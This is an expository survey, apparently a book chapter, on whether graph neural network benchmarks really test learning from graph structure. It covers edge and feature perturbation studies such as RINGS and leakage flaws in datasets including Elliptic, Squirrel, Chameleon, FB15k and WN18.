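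Expressiveness only requires that different graphs get different descriptions. Prediction also requires that graphs with similar labels get similar descriptions, so that what a model learns from one graph applies to others. Giving every graph a unique serial number would separate all 400 pairs but wouldn't help predict anything about a new graph.

The pairs in BREC are also unusual, because researchers chose graphs that message passing can't tell apart. The aggregated features can't separate any of these pairs. Yet on PCQM4Mv2, which has millions of real molecules, the aggregated features had an error of 0.152, compared with 0.259 for the summed features, and adding every invariant didn't lower it further.

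## Perturbing the edges or the features of a benchmark

When researchers compare a GNN with an MLP, they change both the data and the network, so a gap in scores may come from either. In a perturbation study, they keep the same kind of network and change only the data, for example by deleting the edges or by giving each node another node's features. They can do this before or after training, and the two designs measure different things.

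In a retraining test, researchers perturb the whole dataset and train a new model on it. The score measures how much that kind of model can learn from the information that remains. In a test-time perturbation, they train a model on the intact data, freeze its weights and perturb only the test data. The change in score measures how much that trained model relies on the information they removed.

In an invented example, a GNN scores 80% on intact data but 50% when researchers shuffle the edges at test time. A new GNN trained and tested on shuffled edges scores 79%. The first GNN used the edges, because it did much worse once they were wrong, but it didn't need them, because the second GNN did almost as well without ever receiving the real edges. Someone who ran only the test-time perturbation might think the dataset was a good test of learning from links, while someone who ran only the retraining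 test might think the first GNN had ignored the edges.

The two tests together have four possible outcomes:

| | Retrained model scores much lower | Retrained model scores about the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model's score falls at test time** | The model used the edges, and models of this kind do worse without them | The model used the edges but did not need them (the example above) |
| **Original model's score holds at test time** | The edges helped only during training, or the perturbed edges disrupted training | No sign that the model used or needed the edges |

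The bottom-left outcome looks odd, but MLPs distilled from GNNs come close to it, since they benefit from the edges only during training.

The kind of perturbation also matters. A GCN averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, so random edges mix in the features of unrelated nodes. A retrained GCN may then score badly even if the features alone are enough. Deleting every edge avoids this, but doing so at test time may make the graph so unlike the training graphs that a model fails for that reason alone. An unchanged score is also ambiguous. The network trained on 10-regular graphs kept 100% accuracy when the edges were deleted, although it had put most of its weight on the neighbours.

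### Thirteen perturbations of 49 datasets

Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic taxonomy of graph datasets in *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*. They tested 13 perturbations by retraining models, mainly a five-layer GCN whose hyperparameters they kept the same for the original and perturbed data.

Six perturbations change the features and leave the edges alone. Three of these replace a node's features with a constant, with its degree, or with a single random number. The other three filter the features by how quickly they vary from node to node. On large graphs, the filters use a matrix T that mixes each node's features half and half with its neighbours':

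$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(I + D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}\big), \qquad X_{\text{low}} = T^2 X, \qquad X_{\text{high}} = (I - T)X$$

where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. The low filter keeps what a node has in common with its surroundings, and the high filter keeps how it differs from them. A third filter keeps the variation in between.

Seven perturbations change the edges and leave the features unchanged. One deletes every edge, another joins every pair of nodes, and a third rewires half the edges while preserving each node's degree. Three others cut the graph into fragments that reach one, two or three steps from a randomly chosen node, and the last cuts the edges between densely connected regions.

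For each perturbation, Liu and colleagues divided the AUC on the perturbed data by the AUC on the original data. A dataset's list of ratios is its sensitivity profile. They took logarithms of the ratios so that halving and doubling count equally, then grouped datasets with similar profiles. The profiles from six different GNNs correlated above 0.9 with one another, so the grouping doesn't depend much on the choice of GNN.

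| Datasets | Perturbing the edges | Perturbing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs made from images (MNIST, CIFAR10), ENZYMES, PCQM4Mv2 | Mostly small effect | Large effect |
| MolHIV, D&D, MUTAG | Small effect | Moderate effect |
| NCI1, COLLAB, IMDB-B, the REDDIT sets | Large effect | Clear effect on NCI1, none on the social datasets |
| Actor, Cornell, Wisconsin | Small effect | Large effect |
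| Citation and co-author networks, WikiCS | Small effect | Large effect, though degrees make up for some of it |
| Amazon, GitHub and Twitch networks | Small effect | Small effect |

The last three rows are node classification datasets, each a single large graph. Performance depended little on the edges in all 25 datasets of this type. Removing the graph structure caused the largest loss on Flickr, a network of images, where AUC fell to 92% of its original value. Liu and colleagues called this result startling.

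This result is less surprising because guessing gives an AUC of 50, so the ratio can't fall near zero. If a model's original AUC were 70, a ratio of 92% would mean a fall to 64.4, a loss of more than a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. AUC can also stay high while accuracy drops, because it depends only on how a model ranks the nodes for each class. These ratios are therefore compatible with the accuracy gaps of 12 points or more between MLPs and GCNs on Cora.

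Some large effects also need careful interpretation. COLLAB, IMDB-B and the REDDIT sets have no node features of their own, and this GCN averages over a graph's nodes before making a prediction. If every node starts with the same constant, the GCN gives every graph the same prediction once the edges are deleted. XGBoost reached 77.8% on REDDIT-B from the number of nodes alone, so part of the GCN's measured loss there may come from its inability to count nodes rather than from the missing links.

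The synthetic datasets are a useful check on the method because their designers chose how the labels depend on the edges and the features. In Synthie, two kinds of structure and two kinds of features combine to make four classes, so removing either the edges or the features should make some classes hard to tell apart, but not all. In CLUSTER, the task is to sort nodes into six groups, and only one node per group carries its label as a feature. Removing either the edges or the features should make the task impossible. The profiles matched both expectations.

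This method is limited because deleting edges does not remove structural information already encoded in the features. In two other datasets, Small-world and Scale-free, the features are numbers computed from the edges, such as how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. The GCN did well on these without edges, even though the task is to predict the average path length, which depends only on the graph's structure.

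### How RINGS tests whether both sources matter

Coupette and colleagues developed RINGS, a procedure that uses perturbation to check whether a dataset meets their two requirements for a good one. The edges and the features must both carry information about the label, and they must not be copies of each other. The first requirement depends on the task, but the second depends only on the graphs.

RINGS applies three matching perturbations to each source:

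| | Edges | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No edges | All zeros |
| Complete | An edge between every pair of nodes | A unique marker for each node |
| Random | Each pair joined with a fixed probability | Random numbers from a bell curve |

GNNs cannot train on features that are all zero, which leaves five perturbed versions and the original. Coupette and colleagues used 13 graph classification datasets and three architectures (GCN, GAT and GIN), and report tuning 273 models. For each architecture and dataset version, they searched 64 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation. They then retrained the chosen model with different splits and random seeds, and kept the best architecture's 100 scores for each version.

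They compare two versions of a dataset by their whole distributions of scores. Let F(x) be the share of runs on the original data that score x or less, and G(x) the same share for the perturbed data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between them:

$$D = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

Suppose 20 of the 100 original runs score 75% or less, compared with 65 of the 100 perturbed runs. The proportions differ by 0.45, so D is at least 0.45. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, Coupette and colleagues pooled the 200 scores, split them at random into two groups of 100 and recomputed D, repeating this 10,000 times for each comparison. They considered the two versions separable if fewer than 1% of the random splits gave a D at least as large as the observed D, and they lowered this threshold to account for the number of comparisons within each dataset.

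They count the structure as informative if performance is separably better on the original data than on all three versions with perturbed edges. They count the features as informative if performance is better on the original data than on both versions with perturbed features. A task that depends on both structure and features should pass both tests.

### What the retrained models scored

Only COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1 passed both tests on accuracy and on AUC. Peptides, a dataset of small proteins sorted by function, came close. Five datasets passed neither test on either measure: AIDS (another set of molecules), DD, Proteins, REDDIT-B and REDDIT-M. The other four had mixed results. The table gives the average AUC of the best architecture for six of the 13 datasets.

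| Dataset | Original | No edges | Complete graph | Random edges | Unique markers as features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 94.9 | 90.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 85.5 | 87.7 |
| MolHIV | 77.7 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 40.9 |
| NCI1 | 84.3 | 67.9 | 74.1 | 70.1 | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| Enzymes | 82.8 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 53.4 |
| Proteins | 78.2 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
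| REDDIT-B | 84.6 | 74.9 | 81.7 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 79.7 |

NCI1 is the clearest success. Every perturbation lowers the score by at least 10 points, and XGBoost also improved a lot on this benchmark when given features collected from neighbours.

Models do best on Enzymes with no edges, which agrees with the earlier comparisons between GNNs and DeepSets. When Coupette and colleagues removed the edges, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 61.5%. The rise in AUC is less certain, because it was significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but not under the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which mainly detects whether one set of scores is generally higher. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also detects differences in spread, and the scores without edges varied more.

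On Proteins, the six versions are indistinguishable by AUC. Models reach 72.3% accuracy with unique markers and 60.3% with the real features, but this gap is weak evidence about the data. About 59% of the proteins belong to the larger class, so the models trained on the original data do barely better than always guessing that class, whereas other studies report accuracies of 73% to 77%. Coupette and colleagues chose their settings by AUC, and a model can rank proteins well while placing its cut-off between the classes badly.

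The conclusion about REDDIT-B is the most doubtful. RINGS classifies the structure as uninformative because random edges gave a higher AUC than the real ones. But the features in this dataset are node degrees from the original graph, and replacing the edges doesn't change them, so the model with random edges still received the number of users each person had interacted with. The result suggests that the degrees are enough, or that these GNNs used the rest of the structure badly. It doesn't show that the pattern of replies is unrelated to the kind of forum.

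### Statistical significance and the size of an effect

With 100 runs per version, even small differences become significant. Six versions make 15 pairs, and after correcting for that many comparisons, a D of about 0.28 is enough to pass the 1% threshold. Two bell curves of the same width differ by this much when their centres are only about 0.7 standard deviations apart.

On MolHIV, average accuracy was 96.8% with the real edges and 96.4% without any. This difference is small but significant, since accuracy varied between runs by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points and a difference of about 0.1 points could count as separable. Accuracy is a poor measure of the effect here because roughly 96.5% of the molecules are inactive, so a model that labelled all of them inactive would do about as well. AUC fell much further, from 77.7 with the real edges to 59.0 without any.

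More runs would make the test even more sensitive. With 10,000 runs per version, a shift of 0.07 standard deviations would be statistically significant. The runs also reuse the same graphs, so they are not independent samples of new molecules or proteins. Significance across seeds means that a training procedure reliably scores higher on one version of this dataset than on another. Whether the difference matters depends on its size and on whether a better-trained model would remove it. RINGS's letter-like grades for datasets leave out the size, and Coupette and colleagues recommend looking at the full results before judging a dataset.

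### Measuring overlap without training a model

The second requirement, that edges and features should not be copies of each other, needs no labels and no GNN. Coupette and colleagues measure it by calculating the distance between every pair of nodes twice, once from the edges and once from the features. They divide each set of distances by its largest value, so that both run from 0 to 1. Mode complementarity is the average difference between the two sets:

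$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big| D_S(i,j) - D_F(i,j) \big|$$

Here n is the number of nodes, $D_S$ holds the distances along the edges, and $D_F$ holds the distances between features. The experiments use straight-line distance for the features and diffusion distance for the edges, which is based on how a signal spreads through the graph in a set number of steps.

A chain of three nodes, a–b–c, is enough to show the idea if we measure distance by counting steps along the edges instead. The distances are 1 from a to b, 1 from b to c and 2 from a to c, or 0.5, 0.5 and 1 after scaling. The table compares two possible sets of features, with one number per node.

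| Features of a, b, c | Scaled distances a–b, b–c, a–c | Differences from the edge distances | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the features reproduce the chain exactly, so the edges add no information about which nodes are close. In the second row, the two ends look identical even though they are the furthest apart, and complementarity is high.

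A related measure, mode diversity, describes the variation within one source. If m is the average scaled distance between nodes in that source, its diversity is 1 − |1 − 2m|. In a triangle, every pair of nodes is equally far apart, so m is 1 and diversity is 0. In the chain above, m and the structural diversity are both 0.67.

High complementarity does not guarantee that the edges or the features are useful. Random features can look very different from the edges because they are unrelated to them, but they don't help with any task. Coupette and colleagues found that complementarity and AUC usually rose together across the versions of a dataset, but on DD and REDDIT-M they moved in opposite directions. Complementarity also depends on how far the signal spreads. On DD, its average is 0.33 after one step and 0.80 after ten.

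### Which datasets to keep

Using both kinds of evidence, Coupette and colleagues sorted the 13 datasets into three groups:

- **Keep:** MolHIV, NCI1 and Peptides.
- **Realign**, meaning find a better task or a better way to represent the data: AIDS, DD, MUTAG, REDDIT-B and REDDIT-M.
- **Deprecate**, meaning stop using as benchmarks: Enzymes, Proteins, COLLAB, IMDB-B and IMDB-M.

COLLAB is on the last list because of its low diversity scores, 0.30 for the structure and 0.27 for the features, even though it was one of only three datasets to pass both performance tests. Each COLLAB graph consists of one researcher, that person's collaborators and the links among them. No two people are more than two steps apart, and on average about half of all possible links are present, so distances within a graph vary little.

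The node features in COLLAB are again node degrees, so the edges and the features are both structural information. The task may therefore appear to need two sources when both describe the graph's structure. Removing the edges lowers AUC by only 4.4 points because the degrees remain, and replacing the degrees lowers it more because they summarize the graph well.

The two measures also capture different kinds of variation. Diversity concerns distances between nodes within one graph, while the label describes the whole graph. Two research fields could produce graphs that each have low diversity but differ in density, and a model could use density to tell them apart. COLLAB is therefore a poor test of combining features with edges, but low diversity alone seems a weak reason to stop using it as a test of structure. XGBoost did far better on COLLAB with structural descriptors than with the number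 of nodes alone.

A dataset's name does not fully determine its features, either. Liu and colleagues list 89 node features for D&D, whereas Coupette and colleagues describe DD as having none and use features that their software supplied. Their conclusion that DD's features are uninformative may not apply to the version with 89 features.

### The disagreement over MolHIV

Results on MolHIV can depend heavily on the study's design. RINGS reports an AUC 18.7 points higher with the real bonds than with no edges. Liu and colleagues, however, group MolHIV with datasets on which models can reach the usual score without the edges. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues got almost the same score with the real bonds as with an arbitrary Cayley graph.

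The bonds carry usable information if even one kind of network reliably gains from them, and GIN does so in RINGS over 100 runs. The tie in the Cayley comparison doesn't overturn this result, because that comparison used only three runs of weak networks, the best of which scored 69.7 with the real bonds, compared with 77.7 in RINGS.

RINGS probably exaggerates the gain, however. Its score of 59.0 without edges is far below the 69.5 that DeepSets reached in 2024 and the 74.0 that XGBoost reached from summed features. The complete graph, which also contains no information about bonds, scored 69.6 in RINGS. With that score as the baseline, the gain is 8.1 points. The matched comparison from 2024 found a gain of about 9 points, and XGBoost gained 3 when given neighbour information and structural descriptors. These studies did not all use the same splits, but a gain of roughly 3 to 9 points fits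 their results better than 19 or zero.

Such a gain could also fit the grouping by Liu and colleagues. A fall from 78 to 70 keeps about 90% of the score, which looks mild compared with datasets where the score drops almost to chance. Their GCN also had a small MLP after the averaging step, so it could still learn well from the nodes as a set when the edges were removed, and they discarded the bond types from the start.

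### The same controls for single nodes

RINGS covers only whole graphs. For node classification, *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks* (Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra, 2026) runs a similar set of controls before turning to its main subject, removing unhelpful features during training. The controls use a GCN for PubMed and a GIN for Amazon Photo. The scores are accuracies.

| Data | PubMed | Amazon Photo |
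|---|---|---|
| Real features, real edges | 88.85 | 94.04 |
| Real features, no edges (MLP) | 88.65 | 88.73 |
| Real features, random edges | 67.07 | 30.52 |
| Random noise as features, real edges | 76.23 | 89.92 |
| Real features shuffled among the nodes, real edges | 47.42 | 66.76 |

The random graph alone would greatly overstate how much Amazon Photo depends on its edges. Randomizing the edges lowers the score by 63.5 points, but removing them and using an MLP lowers it by only 5.3, so most of the larger loss is damage from the wrong edges. Products in Amazon Photo have about 31 neighbours on average, and a GIN adds the neighbours' features to the product's own, so random edges obscure each product's features with those of about 31 unrelated products. PubMed papers have only about 4.5 neighbours, and random edges do less harm there.

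The result with noise is more surprising, since neither the noise nor the edges describe what a product is. The noise identifies each product, like a name tag. During training, a GNN can learn which tags tend to appear around products of each class. A new product that shares neighbours with labelled products will have some of the same tags around it. On Amazon Photo, noise with edges gives slightly higher accuracy than the real features without edges.

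On Amazon Photo, a model can therefore reach about 89% or 90% accuracy with either the edges or the features alone, and 94% with both. The information in the two sources overlaps heavily but not completely. This overlap also explains why Liu and colleagues found the Amazon datasets insensitive to losing either source, because a retrained model can use the other. On PubMed, a model that uses only the features matches the GCN, while one that uses only the edges scores more than 12 points lower.

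Models scored worse with shuffled features than with noise on all eight datasets that Navarro and colleagues tested. Their theory predicts this when real features differ strongly between classes. After shuffling, papers from the same class have features from different classes, so averaging over neighbours mixes misleading features. Comparing against shuffled features therefore overstates how much the correct features add, just as comparing against random edges overstates the value of the real ones.

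The pattern reverses on Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, where random edges with real features gave far better results than real edges with noise as features. The GNN used for these three networks has separate weights for a node's own features and for the features of nodes at each distance, so it could still use the page's own words when the edges were random.

### Corrupting the data after training

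All the results so far in this section come from models trained on the perturbed data. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead measured reliance at test time. They trained 12 methods on clean graphs, froze the weights, and then deleted between 5% and 50% of the edges. In separate tests, they added random noise only to the features, up to twice each feature's standard deviation.

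At the strongest settings, GAT's accuracy across four node classification datasets fell by an average of 1.5 points with missing edges and 1.3 points with noisy features. DeepWalk, which builds its representations from random walks along the edges and receives no features, lost 9.6 points when half the edges were missing. OFA, a model designed to handle many graph tasks at once, lost 5.9 points with missing edges and 12.0 with noisy features.

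GAT must use the features, the edges or both, because it has no other source of information. Its losses can still be small because averaging over neighbours cancels some of the noise when features are noisy, and the node's own text remains when edges are missing. Deleting half the edges is also a milder corruption than it sounds. If 80% of a paper's ten neighbours share its subject, deleting five at random leaves about four that do and one that doesn't, so the average still points to the same subject. Even DeepWalk, which uses only edges, scored 50.2% after losing half of them, down from about 60%.

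A small drop in performance after deleting some of the edges is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores them. For comparison, GAT's drop is about a sixth of that of DeepWalk, which uses only the edges. Deleting all the edges, or rewiring them to nodes of other classes, would be a stronger test of whether a model relies on them.

Wrong edges tend to hurt more than missing ones. *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) reports that its model, which includes a component for reducing the influence of unreliable edges, still scored lower on CiteSeer with random edges added equal to half the original number (57.3%) than with half the edges removed (65.0%).

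### A biomedical graph where shuffling the edges hurts

Passigan, Zhu and Ning (2025), in *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, applied edge shuffling to a more practical problem, predicting how a drug changes the activity of 978 genes in a given type of cell. Their graph links drugs, proteins, diseases and biological processes, and its features come from models pretrained on molecules, proteins and medical text. A GAT combines information from the part of the graph around the drug to predict the change in each gene's activity.

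The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity for the 50 genes with the strongest response. In all the results below, the test drugs have different core structures from the training drugs.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GAT, real edges | 0.708 |
| MLP with drug and cell features | 0.683 |
| The same MLP with the drug's target proteins added | 0.681 |
| GAT, random features for everything except drugs and cells | 0.572 |
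| GAT, shuffled edges | 0.537 |

Shuffling the edges lowered the GAT's score by 0.171, and Passigan and colleagues conclude that the relationships in the graph are essential to its advantage. But the GAT originally scored only 0.025 higher than the MLP, which uses no edges, so the other 0.146 of the loss put it below the MLP. As on Amazon Photo, most of the drop comes from the harm done by false edges.

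It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the researchers retrained the GAT after shuffling. If they didn't, the fall of 0.171 shows how heavily the trained network relied on its edges. If they did, it shows that this kind of network can't easily learn to ignore bad edges. Either way, the fall doesn't measure how much the real edges add. The lead of 0.025 over the MLP is a better estimate of that.

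That lead was statistically significant, though Passigan and colleagues picked the best of 20 training stages by its score on the test set, which makes the absolute scores somewhat too high. The lead nearly disappeared when they split the drugs at random, so that test drugs often resembled training drugs. The GAT then scored 0.694 and the MLPs about 0.69. The edges seem to have helped only when the model had not been trained on similar drugs.

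## How datasets are built: leaked links, duplicates and features computed from neighbours

A comparison between a GNN and a feature-only model means little if the features already describe the links, or if the training data contain the test answers. Both problems arise when the dataset is built, and researchers can find them by inspecting the data, without training a model.

### Neighbour summaries in the Elliptic data

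*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Elliptic dataset, a graph of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions joined by 234,355 payment flows. The task is to separate illicit transactions, such as ransomware payments, from licit ones. Only 46,564 transactions have labels, and 4,545 of those are illicit.

Each transaction has 166 features. The first 94, which Weber and colleagues call local, describe the transaction itself. The other 72 summarise the transactions directly before and after it, for example by their highest and lowest fees. The table gives F1 scores for the illicit class. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

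| Model | Local features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.457 | 0.481 |
| MLP | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Random forest | 0.694 | 0.788 |

A GCN scored 0.628, and a version with a direct connection from the node's own features scored 0.705. The forest with all features beat both. The paper's results table lists this forest among the models that use no graph information, but its features included the neighbour summaries, and without them it scored slightly lower than the better GCN. The gain from the summaries shows that the graph is important, which is also the conclusion in the paper's text.

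Maganti (2026) repeats the misleading label in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, reporting that a "feature-only" random forest scores 0.821 and the best GNN, a GraphSAGE, scores 0.689. The forest's inputs again included the neighbour summaries. Maganti presents the result as overturning a consensus that GNNs win on this dataset, and quotes the 2019 forest's score as 0.64. That score was actually 0.788, already higher than the GCNs' scores.

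Maganti's better-matched test suggests instead that the edges help slightly. He trained the same network with and without edges, then gave each version's internal representations to a random forest. The forest scored 0.684 with the edges and 0.649 without, even though the features already summarised the neighbours. He also found that the network scored higher with randomly shuffled edges (0.380) than with the real ones (0.290). But GraphSAGE scored 0.689 with real edges in the main experiment, so the shuffling test used a much weaker version of the network and is poor evidence that the real edges do harm.

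### What the "local" features contain

A model trained without the 72 neighbour summaries still gets information from the graph. Elliptic never published exact definitions of its features, so Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked them out in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* by matching the transactions to the public Bitcoin ledger. Only the first 21 local features describe the transaction itself. Most of the rest summarise the histories of the Bitcoin addresses involved, including how much each address has received and how many transactions it has made.

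The neighbour summaries are also computed from every neighbouring transaction in the ledger, while the dataset's edges join only transactions that occurred within about three hours of each other, so the summaries include information about links that are missing from the graph. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) does not give the neighbour summaries to its deep graph models, because those models can collect neighbour information themselves, but all its models still receive the address histories.

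Elliptic computed these histories at a single date after the end of the test period, so the features of a 2016 transaction reflect what its addresses did later. An address's history is also the same in every transaction that involves it. Since a transaction's label depends on who controls its input addresses, a model can memorise a history and the associated label in training, then repeat the label when the address reappears in the test set. The history serves as an identifier, much like the random noise in the Amazon Photo experiment.

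Šafář and colleagues recomputed the features they had identified and matched the released values exactly, which is strong evidence that the leak exists but doesn't show how much it affects scores. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, measured that effect on Elliptic++, an extension that labels addresses instead of transactions. When they recomputed its 55 address features from information available at the time of prediction and split the addresses by date, a random forest's F1 score fell from 0.846 to 0.291. The random forest no longer beat logistic regression.

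The leak may not explain the whole fall, because a later period is harder to predict even without a leak. A dark market closed during the period Elliptic covers, and Weber and colleagues found that even a random forest retrained after every time step did poorly after the closure.

### Duplicated articles in Squirrel and Chameleon

Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia articles, joined by links and described by the nouns they contain. The task is to sort the articles into five levels of monthly traffic. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found groups of articles with exactly the same neighbours and traffic. One group in Squirrel has 48 articles, each with the same 15 neighbours and 370,193 monthly visits. Such duplicates make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 articles and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277.

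Random splits put duplicates from the same group in both the training and test sets. A model can then label a test article by finding a training article with the same neighbours. The duplicates may have different features, so this shortcut relies on the links.

Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates and retrained 17 models. The table shows accuracy on Squirrel for five of them. ResNet uses only the node features, and "ResNet+adj" also receives the node's row of the adjacency matrix, which lists the node's neighbours.

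| Model | Original | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| ResNet+adj | 65.5 | 38.4 |
| FSGNN | 68.9 | 35.9 |
| FAGCN | 47.6 | 41.1 |
| GCN | 39.1 | 39.5 |

On the original Squirrel data, the best graph model beat the feature-only network by 35 points, so the dataset seemed to be an excellent test of learning from links. After cleaning, the largest lead was 4.5 points, with standard deviations of about 2, and FSGNN fell from first place to tenth. Cleaning removed over half the nodes, so smaller training sets could explain some of the losses, but ResNet improved and the GCN's score barely changed.

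The GCN's result also shows that counting duplicates cannot prove that a model benefited from them. Every model that received the edges could have used the shortcut, but the GCN's score on Squirrel gives no sign that it benefited. On Chameleon, which has the same flaw, the GCN's score fell from 50.2% to 40.9% when the duplicates were removed.

Researchers have been slow to abandon the original versions. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) describes the leak but still uses the original versions for its main results and puts results on the cleaned versions in an appendix. *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026) discards both datasets. Newer benchmarks can remove duplicates during construction. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026) compared samples by the original identities of their nodes, so that it could detect copies even if the nodes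 had been renumbered, and removed 2,492 samples, or 4.0% of the total.

### Reversed facts in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. The usual task is link prediction, in which a model ranks all possible answers to a question such as (*A Room with a View*, directed by, ?). Two standard datasets were FB15k, from the general database Freebase, and WN18, from the dictionary-like database WordNet.

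FB15k and WN18 contain many facts that appear twice, once in each direction. Freebase, for example, recorded that James Ivory directed *A Room with a View* under the film and again under the director. A random split often puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. In *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) found that 41,529 of the 59,071 test facts in FB15k and 4,658 of the 5,000 in WN18 had a reversed copy in the training set.

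Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, wrote a simple rule to exploit pairs of relations that reverse each other. It counts how often a fact in one relation comes with the reversed fact in another. Even a perfect pair won't match every time, because about 18% of FB15k's facts are held out in the validation and test sets. The rule therefore subtracts that share from 99% and accepts any pair that matches at least 81% of the time.

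Suppose the training set has 1,000 facts linking a director to a film, and 815 of them also appear in reverse. That share, 81.5%, is high enough for the rule to treat the two relations as inverses. For the test question of who directed *A Room with a View*, the rule finds the training fact that links James Ivory to the film and ranks him first, without needing any other information about him or the film.

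Dettmers and colleagues compared the rule with ConvE, their neural network, on the original datasets and on versions with one relation of each inverse pair removed. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, in which a correct answer counts 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

| Dataset | Inverse rule | ConvE |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 0.660 | 0.657 |
| FB15k-237 (cleaned) | 0.010 | 0.325 |
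| WN18 | 0.963 | 0.943 |
| WN18RR (cleaned) | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The rule matched or beat ConvE on both original datasets, and ConvE's score fell by about half on the cleaned versions. Akrami and colleagues found that cleaning also changed which methods looked best. On FB15k, the model ComplEx put the right answer in its top ten 83.2% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the older TransE. On FB15k-237, the cleaned version, TransE did better, with 47.5% to ComplEx's 42.3%.

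This shortcut would be useless in practice. Freebase added both directions of a fact together, so a fact that was really missing would have no reversed copy to look up.

The cleaned datasets still have flaws. WN18RR kept symmetric relations such as "similar to", where a fact and its reverse use the same relation, so the rule still scores 0.35. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) notes that the WN18RR test set also includes 212 entities that never appear in training, so about 6.7% of the test facts are impossible to predict sensibly. FB15k-237 has relations that hold between every possible subject and object, such as the one between travel destinations and the months for which they have climate data. TransE scores 0.98 on that relation, but the predictions are trivial because every destination has a climate in every month.

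A third dataset, YAGO3-10, has a leak that the inverse rule was not designed to detect. The rule scored only 0.01 there, and Dettmers and colleagues recommended the dataset for future work. But two of its relations, "plays for" and "is affiliated to", largely link the same pairs in the same direction, and together they make up about 65% of the training facts. Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of the 5,000 test facts had a duplicate in the training set. Their rule, which also covers duplicates of this kind, ranked the right answer first 51.6% of the time, more often than the neural models they tested.

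### From an available leak to one that a model uses

Researchers can test whether a model benefits from a leak by scoring it separately on the affected and unaffected test cases. On FB15k, ConvE scored 0.734 on relations with redundant facts and 0.454 on the rest. GraphSAGE was 51.7% accurate on the duplicated articles in Squirrel and 34.7% on the others. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the affected cases may be easier for other reasons. But each uses one trained model on one dataset, so it avoids the changes that come with cleaning the data.

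*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) checked the released code for methods that detect unusual graphs, looking for places where researchers had used test labels to select models. It warns that its findings concern particular versions of the code and don't establish that those versions produced the published results.

Another check is to remove the legitimate information and see whether the task is still easy. *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026) describes GNNs that scored almost perfectly at finding fraud in simulated companies. An audit that ignored all node attributes traced most of this success to telltale link patterns that the simulator had left around the fraud cases. The researchers rebuilt the simulator before running their main study. As with Squirrel, comparing the GNNs with a feature-only model would have made the flawed data look like a good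 test of structure.

### Edges without a reason

Even without leaks, edges can have little to do with the task. In their 2025 position paper, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues criticise benchmarks whose designers joined nodes by a convenient rule without showing that the resulting graph helps.

The image datasets PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP, for example, represent each photograph as a set of regions, with links between those that share a border. According to the position paper, no theory or experiment justifies this representation, and it is unclear whether it helps with recognising objects.

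The paper's own results on COCO-SP are more mixed than this criticism suggests. In the experiment with one model trained on three datasets, the F1 score was 0.012 without edges and 0.041 with message passing across borders. A graph transformer, which lets all regions exchange information, scored 0.114. When trained on COCO-SP alone, the message-passing model scored 0.082 and the graph transformer 0.295. Exchanging information between regions evidently helps, but shared borders may be a poor guide to which regions should exchange it. Each figure comes from a single run.

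The other example is traffic forecasting. The METR-LA and PEMS-BAY datasets contain readings from road sensors, and researchers compute the edges from the distances between them. A common form of the rule gives two sensors at distance d the weight

$$w = e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$$

where σ sets the scale, and deletes every edge whose weight is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, sensors stay connected up to a distance of 1.52σ. With 0.5, the limit is 0.83σ. The position paper calls this choice arbitrary and warns that it may remove connections that matter. Two distant sensors on the same motorway could be more informative about each other than two nearby ones on opposite carriageways.

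Edges of this kind are also redundant if the features include the sensors' locations, because the edges can be computed from the locations, though having the edges might still help a network learn.

### The proposed remedy and its limits

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues want benchmark designers to explain how they constructed the edges and why those edges should help with the task. They also recommend always reporting well-tuned baselines that receive only the set of node features, or a graph that joins nodes with similar features. If a model does as well with the similarity graph as with the original, the result gives no evidence that the original edges add useful information beyond the features.

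These baselines would expose arbitrary edges but miss the other flaws. A set-based baseline would have scored poorly on Squirrel, making the leaked links look valuable. It would have scored well on Elliptic because that dataset's features summarise the links. The baselines are informative only after someone has checked the features for graph information and the splits for duplicates.

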